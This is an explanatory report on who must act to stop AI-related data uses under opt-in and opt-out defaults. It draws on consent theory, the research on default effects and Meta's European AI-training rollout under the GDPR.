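# Who bears the burden of objection in AI oversight

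## What the burden of objection is

Many systems that use AI act unless somebody stops them. In 2025, for example, Ring, the Amazon company that sells video doorbells, introduced Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs and signs of wildfire in footage from its customers' outdoor cameras. According to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*, the feature is on by default. A new report of a missing dog or a fire sets off a scan across every available Ring camera in the neighbourhood, without asking owners for permission again. An owner who does not want this has to open the app's menu, go to the Control Center, select Search Party, and switch off the pet search and the fire watch separately. Owners can also change the settings for each camera individually, according to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*.

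Ring's Search Party feature is less intrusive than it may sound. Popular Science, in *How the Ring Search Party feature works*, pointed out that the software analyses recorded clips in cloud storage, not the live feed, and that the camera's owner still chooses whether to share a clip. The owner therefore has to object to prevent scanning, but clips aren't shared unless the owner agrees.

The burden of objection is the practical task of noticing an action, understanding it and saying no, when the action will go ahead unless someone objects. Who carries it depends on the default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. For Search Party's scans, the camera's owner carries it. People who walk past the camera have no menu for turning the scans off, though they are also affected parties, meaning people whose data, money, work, safety or interests an AI system affects, whether or not they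 use it. The burden matters for human oversight, the arrangements that let people understand, correct or stop an AI system, because many of these arrangements do nothing until a person complains.

### The steps an objection must pass

Stopping an action by objecting to it takes five steps. A person must notice the action, understand it well enough to see how it affects them, and decide that they are against it. Then they must object, which means finding the right switch, form or office. Finally, somebody must heed the objection while it can still make a difference. If any step fails, the action goes ahead as if the person had agreed.

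A person can notice that an app collects their data, understand what that means and switch the setting off, and the information can still get out. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, the ethicist Odia Kane (2026) gives the example of someone who turns off location tracking in a social media app but leaves it on for a ride-hailing app. A company can use the ride-hailing data to fill the gap, which is why Kane argues that switching off a setting is often a false choice.

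The share of people who object effectively is a product:

E = p × n × u × a

Here p is the share of people who would object if they knew and understood what was happening. Of these opponents, n is the share who notice. Of the opponents who notice, u is the share who understand, and of the opponents who understand, a is the share who act and are heeded in time. Because n, u and a are conditional probabilities, figures for the whole population cannot be substituted for them. A survey might find that half of all users had noticed a setting, but n could be higher because opponents may be more likely than others to look for it.

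Some invented numbers show how the product behaves. Suppose that 60 people in 100 are opposed. Half of them notice, which leaves 30. Half of those understand, which leaves 15. If 40% of the 15 act and are heeded, six people have objected effectively:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06

The result is low because these rates multiply, though none of them is especially low by itself. Fixing one step therefore helps less than one might hope. If every opponent noticed, the share of effective objectors would double to 12%, which is still only a fifth of the people opposed.

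### What silence shows

The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the system, now has 94 people in 100 with no effective objection on record. Of them, 54 are opposed, or about 57%, compared with 60% of the whole group. Learning that someone stayed silent should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of what that person wants. The operator also can't infer how many people are opposed from the 6% who objected, because the same figure would result if only 10% were opposed and 60% of them got through all the later steps.

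Silence is good evidence of agreement when nearly everyone who is opposed would manage to say so. The philosopher A. John Simmons describes such a case. A chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. For Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, this silence is genuine consent, and it binds the members as firmly as a spoken yes. But it counts only under five conditions:

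1. The members know that their consent is in question.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If members could object only by doing a perfect back handspring, their silence would not count as consent. But a member who keeps quiet only because they are nervous about the chairman has still consented.

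In the invented example, 45 of the 54 silent opponents never noticed or never understood, so their silence fails the first of Simmons's conditions. The other nine are harder to classify. Some may have met an unreasonable form, or objected and been ignored. Others may have known of an easy way to refuse and not bothered. Simmons would have to count them as consenting even though they dislike the practice, because on his account consent is an act, whatever the person's attitude. Simmons was arguing against the claim that citizens consent to a government by living under it, but his conditions apply to silence generally.

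### The main types of rule

Five types of rule divide the work between the operator and the affected party in different ways.

| Rule | What happens if the affected party does nothing | Who has to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The action waits | The operator, which must ask and get a yes |
| Opt-out | The action goes ahead | The affected party, who must find out and refuse |
| Forced choice | The person cannot continue without answering | Both: the operator asks, the person answers |
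| Appeal afterwards | The action has already happened, and it stands | The affected party, who must contest the result |
| Duty to check | The operator must look for errors and harm anyway | The operator |

A single product can mix these rules, as Search Party does. Appeal afterwards is most likely to fail at the last of the five steps, because a successful appeal may come too late to undo the harm. Of these rules, only a duty to check does not depend on the affected party taking action.

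Political scientists have long studied the choice between waiting for complaints and looking for problems. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) traces the idea to a 1984 analysis by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz of how the US Congress oversees government agencies. Congress can inspect agencies itself ("police patrols") or rely on affected interests to complain when an agency goes wrong ("fire alarms"). McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress because others do the work of finding problems. They added that the prospect of an alarm may deter misconduct.

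Later work found problems with relying on people to raise the alarm. Canice Prendergast showed that people tend to complain only about errors that hurt them. Students protest an unexpectedly low grade but not an unexpectedly high one, and clients complain when an agency denies a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake. An overseer who relies on complaints alone will therefore miss errors in the client's favor. Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec found that a judge who raises the alarm too often may teach the higher court to ignore it. Cameron and Gordon also point to a free-rider problem among voters. Those who inform themselves benefit everyone else, so each voter has a reason to leave it to others. The same reasoning applies to a person who must spend an afternoon contesting an error that affects thousands. A representative objector, such as a regulator or consumer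 association entitled to object on behalf of others, can spread that burden, though it may have interests of its own.

### Objection, proof and liability

The burden of objection falls on whoever must act to stop something. It is easy to confuse with two legal burdens. The burden of proof falls on whoever must establish the facts in a dispute, and liability falls on whoever must pay for harm.

In copyright, the burden of objecting and the burden of proof can fall on different parties. Nottingham (2024), in *On Opting Out of Copyright*, describes the ordinary arrangement, in which anyone who wants to reuse a text must get a licence and be able to prove it, while the rights holder must find and pursue misuse. Under an opt-out rule for AI training, the rights holder must still find misuse, and must also opt out and be able to prove it. This is hard to prove because the opt-out must have been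 in place whenever a crawler (a program that collects web pages) might have visited. Nottingham treats the shift in who must object and the shift in who must prove as a single change, and in practice they may well happen together. But a legislature could keep the opt-out rule and require the developer to keep records showing that no opt-out was present.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) draws the standard distinction for liability. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must first get the holder to agree to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's agreement and pay a value set by the state, even if the holder would have asked for more. Opt-in works like a property rule. Opt-out also gives the holder a veto, but the holder must use it in time. Neither determines who pays if harm results.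 A company may owe damages to a person who never objected, while a person whose valid objection it ignored may be unable to show a loss that a court will compensate.

### Where a default should lie

If noticing, understanding and refusing were no burden, the choice of default would matter much less. Calabresi and Melamed make a similar point about legal rights in general, arguing that with perfect knowledge and no transaction costs, people would trade their way to an efficient outcome from any starting point, although the starting point would still affect who ended up richer. In practice, objecting is a burden, and lawyers and economists have offered three main theories of where the default should then lie.

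The simplest way to set a default is to choose what most people would choose for themselves, so that few have to act. Stone's *Democratic Defaults* describes an economic version from contract law, where much of this thinking began. In that version, a court fills a gap in a contract with the terms that would make the parties best off jointly. Finding out what most people want is difficult. Objection rates will not show it, for the reasons above, so the operator needs surveys or trials. Even a correct guess is not consent. Simmons distinguishes a person who has consented from one who would have consented if asked, and only the first has given anyone permission. Stone also describes a rival view, that morality requires only that people remain free to set their own terms, and that the default may serve other goals as long as they do. That freedom is of little use to someone who has not noticed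 the setting.

A second theory places the burden on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. It grew out of Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents*. Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of an accident or of pollution on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody knows which party that is, they would put the cost on the party that can most cheaply make a deal with the other side to correct a wrong choice. For a product with millions of users, the burden will often fall on the operator. Ring can put one question in its app, whereas each owner has to discover the menu alone. But for some harms it will fall on the owner, who may be the only one who knows that a camera points at a neighbour's bedroom window and can then avoid the problem more easily than Ring can.

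The third theory is about information. In a 1989 article, *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes pick a default that the better-informed party does not want, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to escape it. They called this a penalty default. Their best-known illustration is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to use it as the pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because nobody had told the carrier that they were at stake. This rule gives a miller with a lot to lose a reason to say so in advance. With AI products, the operator usually knows more, so a penalty default would normally be "off", and the company would have to explain what the feature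 does to get users to agree to it. This works only if the company asks honestly, because a prompt that wears people down until they press "accept" gets their agreement without telling them anything.

These theories can conflict. If most Ring owners would be glad to help find lost dogs, the majority's preference favours leaving Search Party on. But Ring knows more than owners do about how the scans work, which favours leaving it off until owners have had an explanation.

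### When an opt-out rule is right

The obstacles that reduce objections under an opt-out rule can also reduce agreement under an opt-in rule. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people are opposed. If only one in ten of the people who need to act under either rule manages to do so, opt-out leaves 54 people with something they do not want, and opt-in leaves 36 people without something they do want. Opt-out then does better when the benefit to each willing person is more than one and a half times the harm to each unwilling person. If only 10 of the 100 are opposed, those numbers become 9 and 81, and opt-out does better as long as the harm is less than nine times the benefit.

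School meals and voter registration plausibly fit the second pattern, and Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* defends automatic enrolment in both. If a state registers eligible children itself, no child goes without lunch because a parent missed a form. Critics of opt-out rules tend to overlook the article's point about autonomy, which is that people have limited attention and every request for a decision uses some of it, so constant asking is itself intrusive. Permission prompts for AI agents make this problem acute.

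A benefit to many people can also depend on many people taking part. A neighbourhood search for a lost dog needs many cameras, and an opt-in rule might leave too few. The results so far are modest. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* cites a figure from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, of 99 dogs found in 90 days, in a country where about ten million pets go missing each year. The number of dogs found would presumably grow with use. The harms counted against the feature have to include those to the people the cameras film, who get no choice under either an opt-in or an opt-out rule.

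In *Active Choosing or Default Rules*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that forced choice is not neutral and can be paternalistic, because some people would prefer not to choose. He proposes weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm from mistakes. By that test, forced choice suits matters that people understand well, where their situations differ and the policymaker lacks the information to set a good default, while a default suits complex and unfamiliar matters. Much of AI is complex and unfamiliar, which favors having a default but leaves open whether it should be "on" or "off". Complexity also means that fewer people understand what they would be refusing, so the operator's choice of default is likely to decide the outcome for most people.

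## How strongly defaults shape what people do

Researchers usually measure the strength of a default by randomly assigning people to make the same decision under either an opt-in or an opt-out rule. If everyone noticed the question, understood it and acted on a settled preference, both groups would end up with much the same result. The default effect is the difference between their results.

In an early experiment of this kind, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people online whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys (*Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, 2002). The default answer varied, and changing it always took one click. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48% ended up on the list, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to avoid it.

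### The size of the average effect

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of that experiment with those of other earlier studies. The meta-analysis included 58 comparisons between an opt-in and an opt-out rule, covering 73,675 people and subjects as different as insurance, flu vaccination and end-of-life care. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83.

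The statistic d, known as Cohen's d, expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare studies that measured different things:

d = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) / standard deviation

This works directly for amounts, such as the sum a person gives to charity. For yes-or-no choices, which made up 38 of the 58 comparisons, Jachimowicz and colleagues used a conversion based on the share of people who end up with the option under each rule:

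d = 2 arcsin √(share under opt-out) − 2 arcsin √(share under opt-in)

On this scale, an effect of 0.68 is equivalent to a rise from 33% to 67%, or from 10% to 38%. In the yes-or-no studies, switching from opt-in to opt-out raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. Other techniques for steering choices tend to have smaller effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite averages of 0.23 for measures that encourage healthy eating and 0.32 for letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'.

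Effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the opt-out rule significantly reduced uptake. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in sampling. The size of the effect can also vary widely when the same experiment is repeated with different people. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, describe one default study run on 11 separate pools of participants. The effect was significant in ten, but its size ranged from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

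Jachimowicz and colleagues tested possible explanations for this variation. They found no clear difference in the effect of defaults between laboratory and field experiments, between online and offline choices, or between decisions with and without real money at stake. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and, less certainly, smaller ones on environmental choices. But most of the variation remained unexplained even after they accounted for every factor they had coded. A company that switches a feature on by default can therefore expect more people to end up with it, but it can't tell from the average effect how many more.

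### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three causes of default effects, taken from earlier work by Isaac Dinner and others. The most familiar is effort, since keeping the default takes less work than changing it. Another is endorsement, which means that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third is endowment, which means that people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternative by what they would lose in switching. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which arbitrarily labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive.

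To test these explanations, two trained raters scored how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each cause. Effects were about 0.3 larger for each additional point the raters gave for endorsement or endowment. Effort made no detectable difference. These results are tentative because the raters judged from descriptions of the studies, and hardly any of the original researchers had measured what participants were thinking. The endowment result was also not statistically significant in one of the checks.

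The surprising finding on effort probably reflects the kind of experiments researchers run. Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that the studies did not vary effort systematically, whereas real organisations often do. Their example is Chile, where people could once refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card. The government later required a notarised statement instead. None of the 58 comparisons includes a change like that, so they can't show how much a long menu or an obscure form would add to the effect.

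Some people also keep a default because they never notice the choice, a cause that ordinary experiments leave out. Participants normally have the question in front of them, so nearly all of them notice it, but many users of an AI product never open the page where the setting is. In the formula from the previous section, n, the share of opponents who notice, is close to 1 in the experiment but may be far lower in the product. Published default effects could therefore understate how many people stay with a setting they have never seen.

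People's reasons for keeping a default matter for consent. Someone who keeps it because they take it as a recommendation has at least seen the choice and decided to trust whoever set it. That trust may be misplaced, since a company can gain from a default that does nothing for its users. People seem to take this into account when they can. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work by David Tannenbaum and others showing that defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them. Someone who keeps a setting because the form is too long hasn't agreed to anything, and neither has someone who didn't know the setting existed.

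### The dispute over publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a failure, so an average of published studies can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that their average was, if anything, too low. A method that looks for gaps in the spread of results and fills them in suggested that eight comparisons with large effects were missing, and adding these raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because one of their tests for bias is unreliable when results vary this much.

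The larger dispute has been about nudges in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or changing their prices much. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and others include reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with other people. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled over 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43 (corrected from 0.45). They detected publication bias, which they judged to be moderate, and calculated that the true average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias were severe.

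Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined many statistical models of how results get published, giving more weight to those that best predicted the data. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a range of 0.00 to 0.14. For nudges that work by providing information, the evidence favoured an average effect of zero by more than 30 to 1.

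Maier and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the group that contains defaults. Mertens and colleagues had sorted nudges into three groups and placed defaults under "decision structure", along with changes to the range of options and their consequences. For this group as a whole, the evidence was evenly balanced between some average effect and none. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the evidence favoured an effect by about 3 to 1. Readers who know only the title of their letter could easily think it showed defaults to be ineffective.

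In a second reply in the same journal, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they made an exception for defaults. They based this on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception is not independent confirmation.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, argues that both replies put too much weight on the average. Their models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half the true effects must be negative, yet 91% of the observed results are positive. In the models, the difference arises because many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much the same if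 most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. In that case, there would not be many unpublished negative results.

The reassessment also puts the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction at 0.26 under one model and 0.44 under the other. Any model that allows for varied effects will produce a positive number here, because even a bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, with a mean of about 0.8 times the standard deviation. The calculation shows how large the successes might be, but is little guide to how common they are. Data Colada, another blog on research methods, makes the more basic objection that an average over such different studies has no useful meaning. That objection seems right here, since the effect of a calorie label has little bearing on whether people will change a privacy setting.

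More recent reviews haven't settled the matter. Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 meta-analyses of nudges, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), which summarises their results, the average was 0.27, but fell almost to zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can go too far. Another meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), gives a separate figure for defaults, though from only 14 results. The estimates that bear most directly on defaults are these:

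| Source | What the estimate covers | d | Corrected for publication bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83) | No |
| Mertens and colleagues | Defaults | 0.62 | No |
| *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* | Defaults | 0.58 (0.17 to 1.00) | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Structure nudges, including defaults | 0.40 | No |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | Structure nudges, including defaults | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | Yes |
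| Maier and colleagues, most precise results | Structure nudges, including defaults | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) | Yes |

The three figures for defaults agree closely, but they draw on overlapping literature and would share any bias in it. The corrected figures are much lower and cover a wider group of techniques. No row gives a corrected estimate for defaults alone.

People who doubt that nudges work outside universities often cite *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020). The paper uses the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The units had recorded every trial, so publication bias could not distort the results. Across 126 trials with over 23 million participants, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of studies from academic journals.

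This comparison is strong evidence about letters and reminders, but it leaves defaults out. DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from their main analysis, though the units had tested only two such nudges, both in one trial. DellaVigna and Linos's 2022 *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* notes that adding them back makes no meaningful difference to the main result, but so few could hardly have changed it. Agencies usually lacked the freedom to change a default, whereas an AI company sets the defaults in its own products.

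Some scepticism about the size of default effects is still reasonable. Regression to the Meat, a newsletter on research into eating less meat, predicts that plant-based defaults will cut meat consumption by only one or two percentage points once ordinary institutions run them without careful supervision. That forecast covers one field, and the largest trial in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues found a much larger effect. Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz (2015), in *Domestic Uptake of Green Energy Promoted by Opt-Out Tariffs*, randomly varied the default for 41,952 German households looking at electricity contracts. Making the more expensive green tariff the default increased its uptake nearly tenfold. Because this result comes from a single randomised trial, it doesn't depend on how anyone corrects a meta-analysis. It seems safe to conclude that defaults can have very large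 effects, but the typical effect is uncertain and may be well below 0.68.

### Pensions, tax refunds and organ donors

The best-known field evidence comes from workplace pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that started enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, where previously they had to sign up. The terms of the plan stayed the same, and anyone could join or leave. Of the employees hired under automatic enrolment, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. Employees were not randomly assigned, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a large difference between people hired a few months apart.

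The default also affected how much people saved. The company had set the default contribution at 3% of pay and the default investment as a low-risk money market fund. Many of the new employees kept both, although few of the earlier employees had picked that combination. Some of the new employees would probably have saved more if they had made their own decision.

Automatic enrolment raises long-run saving much less than the jump in enrolment suggests. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi and colleagues (2024) tracked saving in nine retirement plans over a longer period. Employees changed jobs often, sometimes before they had a right to all of their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Over the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6% of income. Some plans also raised contributions automatically each year unless the employee objected.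 Only about 40% of employees with that default accepted the first increase, and the policy raised saving by about another 0.3% of income.

These two results are compatible. *Emotion Beyond Bias* distinguishes enrolling in a pension, which lasts without further effort, from saving enough over a career, which depends on many later decisions. Defaults are well suited to the first. The same distinction applies to objections. One refusal may keep a person's data out of a single product, but keeping it out of every product requires refusing repeatedly.

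The clearest example of a default failing comes from a field experiment with low-income American tax filers. In *When a Nudge Isn't Enough*, Erin Bronchetti and colleagues (2013) let one group ask to receive part of their refund as savings bonds. For the other group, part of the refund went into bonds automatically unless the person chose otherwise. The default had no effect on saving, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect even one-fifth as large as those in the pension studies. Bronchetti and colleagues suggest that people knew the refund was coming and had already made definite plans to spend it, which a switch to bonds would have disrupted.

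Organ donation shows a different limit, because a default can change who is registered as consenting without changing what happens later. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) compared European countries and found that the share of people counted as consenting was mostly above 90% under opt-out laws and far lower under opt-in laws. But the official count under an opt-out law includes everyone who has done nothing, so the comparison measures legal status as much as people's wishes.

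Actual donations differ much less than registered consent does. Adam Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 17 countries with opt-out laws and 18 with opt-in laws. The opt-out countries had 20.3 deceased donors per million people and the opt-in countries had 15.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors in many opt-out countries still ask the family, and relatives may refuse if they never heard the dead person mention donation. Donation also depends on hospitals having the staff and equipment to identify donors and carry out transplants. Because countries differ in many other ways, this comparison can't rule out some benefit from the law, but it shows that a gap of many tens of percentage points in registered consent need not produce a similar gap in donations.

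### Consent to the use of personal data

Experiments on personal data are closer to the AI cases in this report, though few of them test defaults. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a meta-analysis from 2021, covered 84 nudges from 54 papers, but only four of the nudges were defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2017, so their average can't include experiments on consent to the training of present-day AI models. Cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, are probably the best available substitute.

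Christine Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested several consent banners on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. People accepted tracking more often when the banner gave them a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Designs that steered visitors towards accepting had a large effect on their choices. Utz and colleagues estimated that if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party tracking.

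That figure doesn't measure how many people are content with tracking. A visitor who wants to read a page or buy shoes has little reason to tick boxes for an advertising company's benefit, and many would ignore the banner whatever they thought of tracking.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) tested how the position of the refusal button affects consent by having 40 people browse the web with software that displayed different banners. When the first page of a banner had no button for rejecting everything, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. The study was small, but it varied the effort of refusing, which the experiments in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues did not do systematically. The results suggest that operators can raise consent considerably by adding even a click or two to the process of refusing.

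Unlike a cookie banner, a setting deep in an app's menu does not interrupt the user, and the Search Party switches described in the previous section take several steps to reach. Moving a refusal button one page back can change the answers of about a fifth of people. Putting it behind several menus could plausibly change more, although these banner studies did not test that directly.

### When people override a default

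People are most likely to override a default when they already know what they want. The tax filers in the savings bond experiment, for example, had plans for their refunds. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that strong preferences are one reason defaults seem weaker for environmental choices than for consumer purchases, but they had no measure of preference strength. *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises other research, which found that nudges worked about as well whether or not people were told about them, and whether they decided quickly or carefully. It mattered much more whether people already wanted the option.

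If that is right, defaults mostly move people who lean the same way or have no firm view, and are poor at pushing people into something they clearly oppose. This counts in favour of opt-out rules, because it suggests that the people who care most will tend to opt out and that those who remain are often indifferent or mildly pleased. But the argument only applies to people who know there is something to refuse. A person who strongly objects to AI training won't opt out if they believe their posts aren't part of the training data.

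Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that someone may think a decision is important and still not know what to choose. Such a person will be more willing to put in effort, so a default that works by making the alternatives inconvenient should influence them less, but they may still follow a default that looks like advice. This can easily happen with AI settings, since a user may care about privacy without being able to judge what it would mean for a model to learn from their messages.

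People also have to see what they lose by accepting a default before they will reject it. Employees see their take-home pay fall when their pension contributions go up, and many in the plans that Choi and colleagues studied refused the increase. Training a model on a person's data takes no money from them and normally leaves no trace they would recognise, so nothing prompts them to reconsider.

A default occasionally has the opposite of its intended effect. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues describes a trial in which some patients were given a colonoscopy appointment and others had to arrange their own. Attendance was 63% among those who booked for themselves and 22% lower among those given an appointment. DellaVigna and Linos would not count this as a default, because they reserve the term for cases that change what happens if a person does nothing, and a patient who does nothing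 about an appointment doesn't get a colonoscopy. The distinction explains some of the confusion in this literature, because a default has most power when the operator can complete the action without the person, as in training a model on stored messages.

### How much silence reveals

A default experiment makes it possible to estimate how much recorded agreement depends on the rule. Suppose that nobody refuses simply out of annoyance at an opt-out rule. Then the people who would agree under opt-in would also remain under opt-out, and the rest of those who remain are there because of the default:

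Share of recorded agreement that depends on the default = (uptake under opt-out − uptake under opt-in) / uptake under opt-out

In the health survey experiment, 96% of people agreed to further contact under the opt-out form and 48% did under the opt-in form. If the researchers had used only the opt-out form, they could have reported that 96% of people agreed, even though half of that group, (96 − 48) / 96, would not have signed up under the opt-in form.

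That half was not necessarily opposed. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment on organ donation, in which a third group had to choose without a default. The share who agreed to be donors was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% when people had to choose. By the same calculation, about half of the agreement under opt-out depended on the default, yet the opt-out result was only three percentage points above the forced-choice result, while the opt-in result was 37 points below it. For that question and those participants, an opt-out rule came much closer to what people said they wanted.

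Both experiments have almost the same default effect, so the size of the effect can't reveal whether silent people agree. It does show that their silence is weak evidence. What matters for the strength of that evidence is how much more often willing people stay silent than opposed people:

Odds that a silent person is willing = (willing people / opposed people) × (share of the willing who stay silent / share of the opposed who stay silent)

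In the invented example from the previous section, the last term is only about 1.1, because all of the willing people and 90% of the opposed stayed silent. If only 20% of the opposed had stayed silent, the term would be 5, and 77% of the silent people would be willing instead of 43%. The term moves towards 1 when refusing takes effort or people don't notice that they can refuse. It rises when people have clear notice and can refuse easily, which is why the board members in Simmons's example can consent by saying nothing.

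To learn what its users think, an operator can ask some of them to choose without a default, as the organ donation experiment did with its third group. Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend including a forced choice in future studies because it gives an idea of what people would choose if there were no default. A company could put a yes-or-no question to 1,000 randomly chosen users before setting a default for everyone else. If they all answered, the result would normally be within about three percentage points of what the full user base would have answered. The wording could still bias the answers, and some people would press whichever button came first, but the company would no longer have to guess users' views from the number of objections.

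## Training AI on users' data unless they object: Meta, Anthropic and GitHub

On 27 May 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began training its AI models on the public posts of its adult users in Europe without asking whether they agreed. Anyone who wanted to keep their posts out had to find a form and object. Later that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, moved to an opt-out rule for its users' conversations. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, did something similar in April 2026.

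Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. Meta relied on a different basis, legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without consent if it passes a three-part test. The company must have a real and lawful interest. It must need the data to pursue that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

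When a company relies on legitimate interest, people can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to carry on. Only objections to direct marketing always succeed. Legitimate interest therefore combines an opt-out rule with a duty on the company to weigh people's interests even if nobody complains. But the company does the weighing itself, and a regulator or court may not review the result until much later.

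### From the 2024 postponement to the 2025 start

Meta told Ireland's data protection authority, its lead regulator in the EU, about its training plans in March 2024, according to a timeline in *AI hot mess*, by the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch. In June it emailed users about a change to its privacy policy, in a message Pesch describes as cryptic. To learn that Meta planned to train AI on their posts, users had to follow links through a confusing set of documents. The objection form was so hard to find that journalists and content creators published step-by-step guides to it.

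On 6 June 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, announced that it had complained to authorities in 11 countries. It argued, among other things, that the new policy would let Meta use private data as well as public posts. Four days later Meta published a statement limiting the plan to public content. The Irish authority then asked Meta to postpone the training, and Meta did so, saying it was disappointed.

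Meta announced a new start on 14 April 2025, giving users about six weeks to object before training began. On 12 May, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop the training. The night before the hearing, the Irish authority announced that Meta could go ahead if it took certain measures. The court refused the injunction on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later.

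A second organisation, the Dutch foundation SOMI, went to court on users' behalf after training had begun. It applied in Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June, and the court dismissed the application in August. The judges reasoned that the matter wasn't urgent because SOMI had known of the plans since April and had waited too long. SOMI answered that Meta's description of the training had kept changing. Pesch also finds the ruling odd, since applying to stop something already happening is normally a different case from applying to prevent it.

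### What an objection covers

Training on a post adjusts a model's numerical weights but doesn't store the post as a separate item that Meta could find and delete. According to Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a Q&A from the city's data protection authority, no current technology can remove the post's influence on the weights. An objection made after training only stops Meta from using the posts in future training. Meta planned to use everything public on a profile, however old, so someone who objected a few weeks late could have lost control over ten years of posts.

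The form was easy to complete for users who found it. They didn't have to give reasons, although Article 21 would have allowed Meta to ask for them, and they received a confirmation in the app or by email. One objection covered all of a person's linked accounts, but each unlinked account needed its own. Objections from 2024 still counted if Meta had confirmed them. Pesch suspects that some early objections may have failed, because the form was inadequate before the Irish authority got Meta to improve it.

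A bigger limitation is that an objection applies to an account, not a person. If a friend posts a photo of someone who has objected, Meta can still train on it unless the friend objects too. The Hamburg authority can only suggest asking the friend to object or take the photo down. If five friends have each posted a public photo of the same person, and each independently has an even chance of objecting, the chance that all five photos stay out of the training data is about 3% (0.5⁵). Pesch adds that nobody can object to the use of personal data posted by an institution's account, such as a school's or a sports club's.

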